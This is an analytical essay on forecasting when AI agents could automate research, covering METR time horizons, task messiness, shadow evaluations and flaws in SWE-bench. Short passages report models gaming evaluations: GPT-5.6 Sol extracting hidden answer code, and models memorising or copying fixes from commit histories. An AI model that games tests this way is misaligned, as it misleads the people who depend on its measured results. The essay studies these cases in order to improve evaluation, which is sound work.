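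The method also depends on longer tasks being harder, and this isn't true of every set of tasks. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid. OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, even though price should be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours. The reason is still unclear, according to METR's note.

If the success rate doesn't fall as tasks get longer, *s* in the curve is close to zero and the horizon is meaningless. An agent that completes 45% of both short and long tasks never reaches 50%, so it has no horizon to extrapolate. If it completed 55% of both, its horizon would be infinite.

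One possible explanation is that price is a poor guide to how long a job takes, since an urgent small job can pay well. SWE-Lancer would then be only weak evidence against time horizons. Another possible explanation is that task length explains less of the difficulty in ordinary freelance work than in METR's suite. A forecaster could distinguish these explanations by timing people on the SWE-Lancer jobs.

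### Success rates and cheating

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays every date. The highest 50% horizon in METR's series is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026. Malo and colleagues put the same model's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours. The difference is a factor of 5.6, or 2.5 doublings, which takes ten months at four months per doubling. In their own projections the delay is a year, and the faster trend reaches the work-month at 80% success in September 2028. Their slower trend, fitted to models since 2019, reaches it in August 2030. The two trends reach the work-year at 80% success in January 2030 and August 2032, respectively.

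The relevant success rate depends on how easily someone can check the work. If a test suite can reject bad code automatically, an agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful, at least on tasks where a second attempt can succeed. According to METR's note, some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is difficult need success rates of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. Epoch AI extended Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve to 99% and got a horizon below one minute.

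METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it can't measure them. In its note, METR estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of tasks were impossible because of faulty scoring, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

Even the 80% horizon can be misleading, because METR fits only two numbers, *H* and *s*, to each model's results, so results on very long tasks affect the estimate for short ones. If an agent improves only on long tasks, raising *H* from 12 to 15 hours and lowering *s* from 1 to 0.8, its 80% horizon falls from 3 hours to about 2.7, although the agent hasn't become worse at anything.

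People fail too, so a 100% success rate may be the wrong standard for agents. Epoch AI notes that METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks they attempted. But many of those failures seem to have come from boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise, and the way METR paid testers encouraged them to give up early, so the result doesn't show that a company's own engineers would fail half of their hour-long tasks.

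Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR considers a model to be cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

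A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, passes 40 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 40. With *s* = 1, the three obvious ways of scoring the cheating give very different horizons:

- as successes, the success rate is 60% and the horizon is 24 hours;
- as discarded runs, the rate is 50% and the horizon is 16 hours;
- as failures, the rate is 40% and the horizon is about 11 hours.

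The highest and lowest values are 1.2 doublings apart, which moves a date by nearly five months if each doubling takes four months. None of the three values is clearly right, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts can affect how often models cheat.

### When the tasks run out

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that METR believes take people at least eight hours. METR measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 could complete 14 of these at least some of the time, which left few tasks for measuring the upper limit of its abilities.

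This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches one work-month in July 2026 from a starting horizon of 66 hours, and in October 2027 from a starting horizon of 5.3 hours. Fitting a line through many models averages out much of this noise, but it can't remove an error that affects all the long tasks.

Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher, raised this problem about the long tasks without measured times. If METR systematically misjudged their length, it could also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. Suppose it overestimated them by a factor of two, so that Opus 4.6's true horizon was 6 hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours six months earlier, so the doubling time between the two models would be about eight months, rather than the three and a half implied by the published figures. Two models are a poor basis for a trend,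 but the example shows that estimated times can determine whether recent progress looks slow or fast.

Errors that affect tasks of every length by the same proportion shift the forecast date much less, because they leave the doubling time unchanged. If METR used ordinary averages of human times, the averages would be about 25% higher. With a doubling time of four months, that would make the forecast date only about six weeks earlier.

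Testers' unfamiliarity with the tasks may cause a larger constant error. METR's testers start each task with little background, as a new employee would, so METR thinks their times probably overstate how long professionals need for equivalent work in their own jobs. If someone who already knew the project were three times as fast, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to four hours of that person's work. A forecaster whose threshold is a month of an experienced employee's work would then need to add 1.6 doublings, or about six months, to the forecast.

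Since early 2026, METR's suite has been running short of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR called the suite nearly saturated. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its published results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That September, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks, one of which was a constrained version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

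On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

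Longer tasks should make it possible to measure stronger models, but forecasters can't simply add the new results to the old trend line. The January revision changed GPT-5's horizon by more than half even though the model was the same. To tell whether progress or the tasks changed, METR has to test some of the same models on both suites, as it did in January.

### One person's hours or a team's calendar time

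Task length starts to become a doubtful measure at several weeks of work. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. They can share a month-long project fairly easily, and they nearly always can and should share one that takes several person-years. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some might divide a project into parts for others to do, and together they might make progress on projects of any size.

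METR already excludes the simplest version of this. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could do the problems separately. Most large software projects fall between a set of separate problems and a single indivisible task.

One of Cotra's colleagues has therefore proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. For the tasks in METR's suite, which take up to about 20 hours, this has been very similar to the time one person would need, but the two could diverge rapidly for longer tasks. Suppose a project would take one person 2,000 hours but a well-organised team only 250. Starting from 12 hours, 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away and 250 hours is 4.4. With a doubling every four months, measuring by the team's time instead of one person's moves the date from July 2028 to July 2027.

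If team time is the better measure of difficulty, steady progress in team time would look like accelerating progress when measured in one person's hours. Cotra thinks this acceleration may have been starting in early 2026. If so, the dates in the table are too late, at least for projects that agents can divide among themselves.

She doubts that dividing the work will solve the whole problem. People who work on one part of a large project still benefit from understanding how it fits together. Splitting a six-month project so precisely that nobody needed this understanding might itself be a two-month task. If the time horizon doubles every four months, agents would reach a two-month horizon in September 2027 and a six-month horizon in March 2028, so dividing the project would let agents do it six months earlier at most.

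A long horizon is also ambiguous about how much help the agent gets. Human projects that last for months usually require collaboration, but according to METR's note, the suite had no tasks in which an agent exchanges several messages with a person. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can complete a three-year project with the feedback an employee would normally get from a manager, or it could mean that the agent can do the whole job alone, which is much closer to full automation.

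## The gap between test tasks and research projects

Research involves collaboration, unclear goals, limited budgets and results that no program can check, all of which METR's tasks leave out. An agent that completes half of METR's 12-hour tasks may therefore complete far fewer than half of the 12-hour pieces of work in a research project.

### METR's messiness scores

METR looked for this shortfall in its original time-horizon study. Its researchers listed 16 "messiness" factors, such as novel situations, limited resources and real-time coordination, which they expected to be more common in real work than in test tasks and to cause difficulty for agents. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the tasks, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a retitled version of the study. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has.

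The tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict. Success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional messiness factor (slope = −0.081), and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that task length did not explain (*R*² = 0.251). But when METR split the tasks into messier and cleaner groups, agents had improved at similar rates on both.

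These findings suggest that messiness delays a milestone without changing the pace of progress. The delay can be roughly estimated by assuming that each messiness factor divides the odds of success by a constant. A research paper has 5.8 to 11.8 more factors than the average test task, so subtracting 8 percentage points for each would take away 47 to 96 points, and an agent that starts at 50% has only 50 to lose. Near 50%, losing 8 points divides the odds by about 1.4, and on METR's curve with *s* = 1 the time horizon shrinks in the same proportion. The horizon for research papers would then be 7 to 47 times shorter than the horizon for test tasks. This gap is 2.7 to 5.6 doublings, or a delay of 11 to 22 months if each doubling takes four months.

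There are good reasons to be cautious about this figure. METR chose factors that people thought were hard for the agents of the time, so the scores may exaggerate the effect of messiness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warns that adjustments based on these scores may work less well for much later models. Longer tasks also tended to be messier, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores, so the effects of length and messiness are hard to separate.

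### Tasks messier than any in the suite

A more basic objection is that the suite has no very messy tasks. METR's "messier" group is messy only relative to the rest of the suite, and a research paper is messier than any of the tasks used to compare the trends. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own account of how its tasks differ from real ones: none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) points out that goals in real workplaces can also change during a project.

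The objection still applies after METR's January 2026 expansion, because the long tasks METR added came from the same family as the old ones. They were HCAST tasks that had since passed METR's quality checks. METR also removed or rewrote tasks with confusing descriptions. This makes a test fairer but less like real projects, which often begin with a confusing description.

Adding longer self-contained tasks could even widen the gap. Most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained, according to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. A self-contained 200-hour task resembles very little ordinary work, though a one-hour one may resemble a good deal of it.

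METR tested agents on one small set of real tasks, unresolved issues in its own code repositories. Outside contractors took much longer on these than the people who maintained the code. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. So at least part of the gap comes from the same unfamiliarity that slows METR's testers.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that depends on judgement. Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. On the judgement tasks, Newsroom America reports that models failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical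 arguments.

These results confirm that the gap exists on messier work, but they can't show whether the trend there is the same. If METR's staff find none of the models' evaluations useful, every model scores zero, and METR can't calculate a doubling time. METR would need a graded score, or easier versions of the same task, to see whether newer models are getting closer to producing a useful one.

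### Code that passes and code that people accept

Testers can measure part of the gap by asking people whether they would use work that passed an automatic test. SWE-bench counts a repair as successful if the repaired program passes its tests. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that the software's maintainers reviewed repairs that had passed and rejected half of them for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

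An agent that passes 60% of the tests would then produce acceptable code about 30% of the time. The effect on the time horizon depends on which repairs the maintainers reject. If they reject half at every task length, even an agent that passes every test never exceeds a 50% success rate at any length. If they accept nearly all the small repairs and reject most of the large ones, the agent still has a horizon, but a shorter one. A forecaster therefore needs rejection rates by task length, not just an overall rate.

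The rejection rate is also hard to interpret on its own. Maintainers often send back patches that people wrote, and some breaches of convention take only minutes to fix. A fair comparison would mix human and AI patches, hide who wrote them, and record how long each takes to fix.

The overstatement will be hard to remove from automatically scored tests. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a program can grade, and METR observes in its note on limitations that any task with an automatic score can become part of that training. To build an automatically scored test that doesn't overestimate real performance, METR would have to make tasks that are more realistic than the ones developers make for training.

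### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human graders instead of automatic scoring. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote it to grade what the agent wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online or recall it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

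The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tabular data has shifted away from the data it was built on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for GPUs, and open access to the web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

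The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with no human help beyond logistics and a late request to make the writing clearer. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They liked the literature reviews, found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, and thought a few minor findings were interesting. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out what went wrong after this good start, and describe five failures.

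- Poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic data. One tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could.
- Uncreative responses to criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but the agents answered by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
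- Failure to backtrack. The agent working on data shifts tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours. It never looked for a new one, although it had more than four days left.
- Poor awareness of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper.
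- Instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and only one agent used the paid review it had been given.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software to check whether their agent software had caused the failures. The new agent found a better dataset but otherwise failed in mostly the same ways. It also managed its budget badly, though in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

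Two cases show very little about how often agents succeed, because agents that succeeded at half of such projects would still fail both a quarter of the time. The low scores make bad luck a less likely explanation than two failures alone would, but the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

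Failure on projects of this size is also hard to use as a measure of the gap, because an agent with METR's kind of time horizon should usually fail at them even if they are tidy. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and *s* = 1, it would complete a 500-hour task about 3% of the time. Each agent had only one question from its paper, but even if that amounted to 100 hours of human work, the chance would be only 14%. No human team attempted the same questions in six days, so the right length is a guess.

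The way the agents failed is better evidence of a gap than the rejections are. The engineering remained sound for six days, and most of the decisions that ruined the papers came on the first day. If length had been the main difficulty, one would expect engineering mistakes to accumulate until the project collapsed. More time probably wouldn't have helped, because the agents left so much of their budget unused.

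### Work that is cheap to check

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research distinguished between most other work and software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. On these software tasks, an agent can write tests, work until they pass, then add more tests and continue. It makes plenty of bad decisions, but the tests catch many of them, so few are fatal. Developers can also train models on such tasks, which gives agents a second advantage.

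Greenblatt put the 50% time horizon on these tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, though he had expected about four times. In his own trials, agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on software projects. On an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding and choosing ideas, and spent most of their effort on small adjustments. He judged the results himself and hasn't described the projects in detail, so these are rough impressions.

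Some of the difference may come from how easily the work can be divided. Someone rebuilding an existing program can choose one failing test, fix it and hand the project to the next person, so a long series of people could finish it in shifts of a few days. Greenblatt accepts that the horizon on such tasks may be only a few days when measured by shift length, but adds that an agent able to do week-long shifts might still speed up AI research a lot.

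Greenblatt thinks little of current AI research is easy to check. Experiments at AI companies tend to be expensive to run or to require judgement to choose, design and interpret. Building infrastructure and making programs more efficient come closer to being easy to check. If agents became extremely good only at easily checked tasks, research would speed up moderately, but the work people still had to do would then limit it.

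Greenblatt nevertheless raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, partly because he believes much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that fast engineers with ordinary judgement could do. If he is right, AI companies may not need many papers that depend on the judgement the shadow evaluations tested, so that judgement affects the date of full automation less than it seems to. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of AI development depends on open-ended research.

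### A trial on one person's job

Research organisations also do work that neither software suites nor conference papers represent. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a February 2026 test of agents on three tasks that staff had already done. The writer who ran the test spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trial and forecast when an agent would do each task well enough for him to use the result.

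| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that he would rather start again | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
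| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | One agent struggled to copy and paste; another copied the text but invented footnotes | 10% | mid-2028 |

The order of the dates is a problem for any forecast that relies on task length. Moving an article takes the writer about two hours, and he guessed that rebuilding the website would take several days, yet he expected agents to be able to rebuild the website first. He also found writing an article easier than building the website, but expected it to be the last of the three tasks that agents could do.

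METR's results for different kinds of work explain the copying task quite well. An agent with a five-hour horizon and *s* = 1 should complete a two-hour task about 70% of the time. If its horizon for visual computer use is 100 times shorter, or three minutes, the chance is about 2%. The article is harder to explain this way because nobody has a time-horizon trend for good writing, and the writer based his date on intuition.

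This trial is limited evidence because one person chose the tasks, instructed the agents and judged the results by his own taste, and developers have released much stronger models since. It would be more useful to forecasters if he repeated it with each new generation of models, as he proposes, and if people in other jobs did the same. It would also need new tasks over time. Once agents can prepare good podcast questions, he expects the harder task to be asking good follow-up questions during the recording, which a list drawn up in advance would miss.

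Realistic tasks don't remove the gap if they are still tidy. Epoch AI gives the example of GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that hundreds of experts helped build from real tasks across the US economy. GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

### A delay, a slower trend or a barrier

A forecaster can account for the gap in three ways, which lead to very different forecast dates. Let *H* be the time horizon on test tasks, *R* the time horizon on research work, and *g* = *H*/*R* the gap between them.

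If *g* is constant, the research horizon follows the same trend as the test horizon with a delay of *d* × log₂ *g*, where *d* is the doubling time. If the research horizon doubles more slowly than the test horizon, *g* and the delay both keep growing. If some necessary part of research isn't improving at all, that part is a barrier, and extrapolation can't give a date for automating research.

The table starts from a test horizon of one working week (40 hours) in November 2026 and shows when agents would reach a working year (2,000 hours). The gap and the doubling times are invented.

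| Form of the gap | Research horizon now | Doubling time | Date for a working year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gap | 40 hours | 4 months | October 2028 |
| Fixed delay, with a tenfold gap | 4 hours | 4 months | November 2029 |
| Slower trend, with the same gap today | 4 hours | 8 months | November 2032 |
| Barrier | 4 hours | none | none |

The evidence for a fixed delay is mostly indirect. METR found similar trends on its messier and cleaner tasks, and horizons for visual computer use are far shorter than those in the main series but have grown at about the same rate. In April, Greenblatt thought that horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that the difference wasn't growing quickly. If horizons double every four months, that difference would delay a milestone by only four to six months.

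Other evidence points to a slower trend. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the length of task that agents complete at 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. Greenblatt thinks agents' judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. If judgement replaces engineering as the main limit, research could follow the fast trend for a while and then the slow one.

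Of the three forms, a barrier is the hardest to establish. The agents in the shadow evaluations never started over, even after repeated rejections, and METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. But we would see failures like these on long, difficult projects today under any of the three. The AI reviewers also give some reason to doubt that poor judgement is permanent. They criticised the agents' papers on many of the same grounds as the experts did. If models can recognise good research better than they can do it, developers could use their reviews in training. Since both papers were bad, nobody knows whether the reviewers would have approved a good one. Someone could test this fairly easily by giving them a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers.

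To tell the three forms apart, researchers would need to test several generations of models on both kinds of work. The research tasks should range from an hour to several weeks, with times from people who know the field, and reviewers should grade human and AI attempts without knowing which is which. The most important tasks are the short ones, such as deciding which experiment to run next, which might take an expert an hour, or redesigning one that failed, which might take a day. If agents improve at these as fast as they do on METR's suite, the gap is a delay. If they improve more slowly, the gap is a slower trend. If several generations make no progress even on the one-hour tasks, a barrier becomes plausible.

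A reliable answer would take time. With the doubling times in the table, the research horizon would grow eightfold in a year under a fixed delay and 2.8-fold under a slower trend. METR says the error bars on its horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so one year of data might not distinguish the two. The difference would be much clearer after two years, when the growth would be 64-fold under a fixed delay and eightfold under the slower trend.

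Testers could learn something sooner by repeating the shadow evaluations with a little human help. An expert might spend an hour choosing the data, or tell the agent on the second day to abandon its approach. If an hour of advice turned a rejected paper into an acceptable one, agents could greatly speed up research even if they couldn't yet do it alone. A forecaster would then need one date for when agents greatly speed up research and another for when they can do it without help.

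## How public attention to a task changes its trend and the forecast

Public attention to a task probably explains part of the gap between test results and research ability. Developers train their models for well-known tasks and the answers leak into training data, which changes the trend. Attention also changes what people expect, because forecasters extrapolate the charts they know. For example, AI 2027 extrapolated METR's time-horizon chart to predict when superhuman coders would arrive.

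Either effect can occur without the other. Forecasters could rely heavily on a chart whose tasks no developer trains for. A developer could also speed up a benchmark's trend by training hard for it, even if forecasters ignore that benchmark.

### When the date comes out too early or too late

Suppose a forecaster can measure the time horizon on a proxy task but not on research work. The milestone is six doublings away on both, and the forecaster assumes both horizons double at the same pace. The numbers below are invented.

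| Where developers put extra effort | Proxy doubles every | Research horizon doubles every | Forecast wait | Actual wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both equally | 4 months | 4 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Mostly the proxy | 4 months | 6 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Mostly research work | 6 months | 4 months | 36 months | 24 months |

If developers work harder on the proxy task than on research skills, models improve faster on the proxy than at research, and the forecast date is a year too early. This could easily happen with programming problems that customers use to compare models.

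The forecast is a year too late if a company trains its models directly for research work and the proxy gets little public attention. A company could train its models on records of its own engineers rescuing failed training runs, and no public benchmark would show the effect. A forecast can also be late because training has changed since the data were collected. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that training models to act on their own over many steps is more likely to speed up the time-horizon trend than to slow it.

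A leak of answers into training data affects the forecast differently from steady extra effort. Suppose a milestone is six doublings away, at four months per doubling, and a leak doubles the measured horizon once without any change in ability. The milestone now looks five doublings away, so the forecast is four months too early. If the forecaster also estimates the pace from the year of the leak, three real doublings and one false one look like a doubling every three months. Five doublings at that pace take 15 months instead of the true 24, so the forecast is nine months too early.

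Public scores can also give a misleading trend even if nobody has trained for the test. Baack et al. describe the benchmarks in press releases and company blogs as a curated subset that highlights each model's strengths. A forecaster who collects scores from these announcements will probably see faster progress than one who runs every model on the same tests.

Developers also differ in how many areas they have the resources to work on. *Epoch AI's 9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* raises the possibility that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, concentrate their limited resources on a few central areas such as coding. The extreme case is "benchmaxxing", or putting high benchmark scores first. This narrow focus would make weaker developers look closer to the leaders than they are, but it wouldn't affect a trend fitted to the best models unless a weaker developer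 held the record.

### Popularity and saturation

If developers trained mainly for famous benchmarks, one would expect those benchmarks to saturate sooner. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such patterns in 60 text-only benchmarks. For each benchmark they compared the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅, and calculated a saturation index

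*S* = e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE.

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a benchmark with *n* questions had only √*n*, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating. An *S* near 1 means the top models are too close to tell apart. On a benchmark of 500 questions where the best model scores 81% and the fifth-best 78%, *S* is 0.94.

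Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation. Benchmarks with more citations tended to have a higher index, but older benchmarks have had more time to be cited. After controlling for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). Saturation had almost no correlation with the number of developers' technical reports that mentioned a benchmark (0.05, *p* = 0.73). Akhtar and colleagues conclude that age and cumulative exposure explain the pattern better than adoption alone, though they say their analysis doesn't identify the cause.

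This is weaker evidence against an effect of attention than it may seem. Nearly all the benchmarks were fairly well known. Those from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports, and many of the others came from highly cited papers. The study therefore mostly compares famous benchmarks with slightly less famous ones. With about 60 benchmarks, a correlation of 0.22 is also compatible with anything from no relationship to a moderate correlation of nearly 0.5.

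Age is hard to interpret too. Developers have had more exposure to an older benchmark, but it also dates from a time when models were weaker, so its questions are probably easier for today's models. Controlling for age may therefore remove part of the effect of attention along with the effect of general progress. The share of saturated benchmarks rose only from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five years old, and this trend wasn't significant on its own. But when Akhtar and colleagues combined all the factors in one model, age was one of the two most consistent predictors. The other was the number of questions, but that relationship is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

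The index's main limitation for forecasters is that it measures how close the top models' scores are to one another, not whether those scores overstate the models' ability. If every developer trains equally hard for a benchmark, the scores bunch together and the index rises. If only one developer does, its model pulls ahead and the index falls, even though that model's inflated scores would mislead someone fitting a trend.

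Akhtar and colleagues also found similar saturation in public benchmarks and in benchmarks with private questions. This is plausible, because developers can still train on similar questions when the real ones are hidden. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that hiding the questions makes no difference.

### What the SWE-bench audits found

SWE-bench Verified provides more direct evidence. It is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in August 2024, after experts had removed faulty ones. It became a standard measure of coding ability in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

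OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly of two kinds:

- 35.5% had tests that demanded details of implementation the description never mentioned. One set of tests, for instance, works only if the solution contains a function called `get_annotation`.
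- 18.8% had tests for extra features that the description left out.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's identification number.

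Faulty tests and leaked answers distort the trend in opposite directions. The faulty problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the announcement, which looks slow if the ceiling is 100%. On an S-shaped curve that levels off at 84%, those six points represent about three and a half times as much progress in capability as on one that levels off at 100%. A forecaster who didn't know about the faults could have mistaken the benchmark's limit for a levelling off in coding ability.

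But models can score above 84%, because they pass some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added this parameter, which could have come from release notes in its training data. Leaked information is especially useful on faulty problems, since a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details that the tests require but the description leaves out. Once models solve most of the sound problems, further gains may therefore come largely from memorization.

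OpenAI develops models and has an interest in which benchmarks people use, so outside checks are useful. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. However, in its analysis of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI cites estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors, and 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model. The true ceiling is therefore uncertain, and so is how much progress the last few points represent.

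In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also began tracking it, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says developers are moving to it from SWE-bench Verified. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that about 30% of the tasks are broken and that the company has withdrawn its recommendation.

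Some of these tasks are too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, but human reviewers found that for 9.4% of the tasks the tests were lenient enough for an incomplete solution to pass. A model that solved every sound task but no broken ones would score only 70%, so the top score of 80.3% requires passing about a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests could account for much of this, and copying could account for some. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

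Forecasters would have drawn very different conclusions from the two benchmarks. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew by a factor of 1.4 in six months on SWE-bench Verified and by a factor of 13 in eight months on SWE-bench Pro. Attention may not explain the difference, since the periods differ and coding agents did improve a lot. To see whether attention contributed, someone could compare monthly scores on SWE-bench Pro before and after OpenAI's recommendation with scores on less popular coding tests over the same months.

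Problems in a well-known benchmark can also affect other proxies. Brown and colleagues judged their short adaptability test by how well it correlated with SWE-bench. If memorization raised some models' SWE-bench scores, a test that correlates with those scores may be a worse guide to programming ability than it appears.

### What forecasters expected of a famous benchmark

The clearest evidence about expectations comes from a survey described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to forecast the best scores on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. SWE-bench Verified was probably much better known than Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.

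| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, the famous benchmark, and underestimated it on the obscure one. According to Epoch AI, some expected attention to speed up progress on SWE-bench Verified, because many laboratories optimise for it and Anthropic often put it first when announcing a model. Others thought its tasks especially suited to reasoning models, or expected scores to climb quickly to a ceiling near 90%.

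For Cybench, some respondents said the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Many also expected developers to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that excels at hacking tests attracts scrutiny. Attention would then slow the public trend by discouraging publication. That didn't happen with Cybench in 2025, but it could matter for automated research. If a high score on a research benchmark came to look dangerous, companies might keep their best results private, and forecasts based on public data would predict automation later than it happens.

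These explanations come from only a few dozen respondents, and the people who explain their answers may not be typical. The contrast could also have several other causes.

The starting scores may explain much of it. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had measured o1 at 45% on Cybench, so the 35% they gave respondents was ten points too low. SWE-bench Verified had the opposite problem. OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for o3 during the survey, but that was the best of five attempts, and the survey counted only single attempts. The best single-attempt score that December was 62%.

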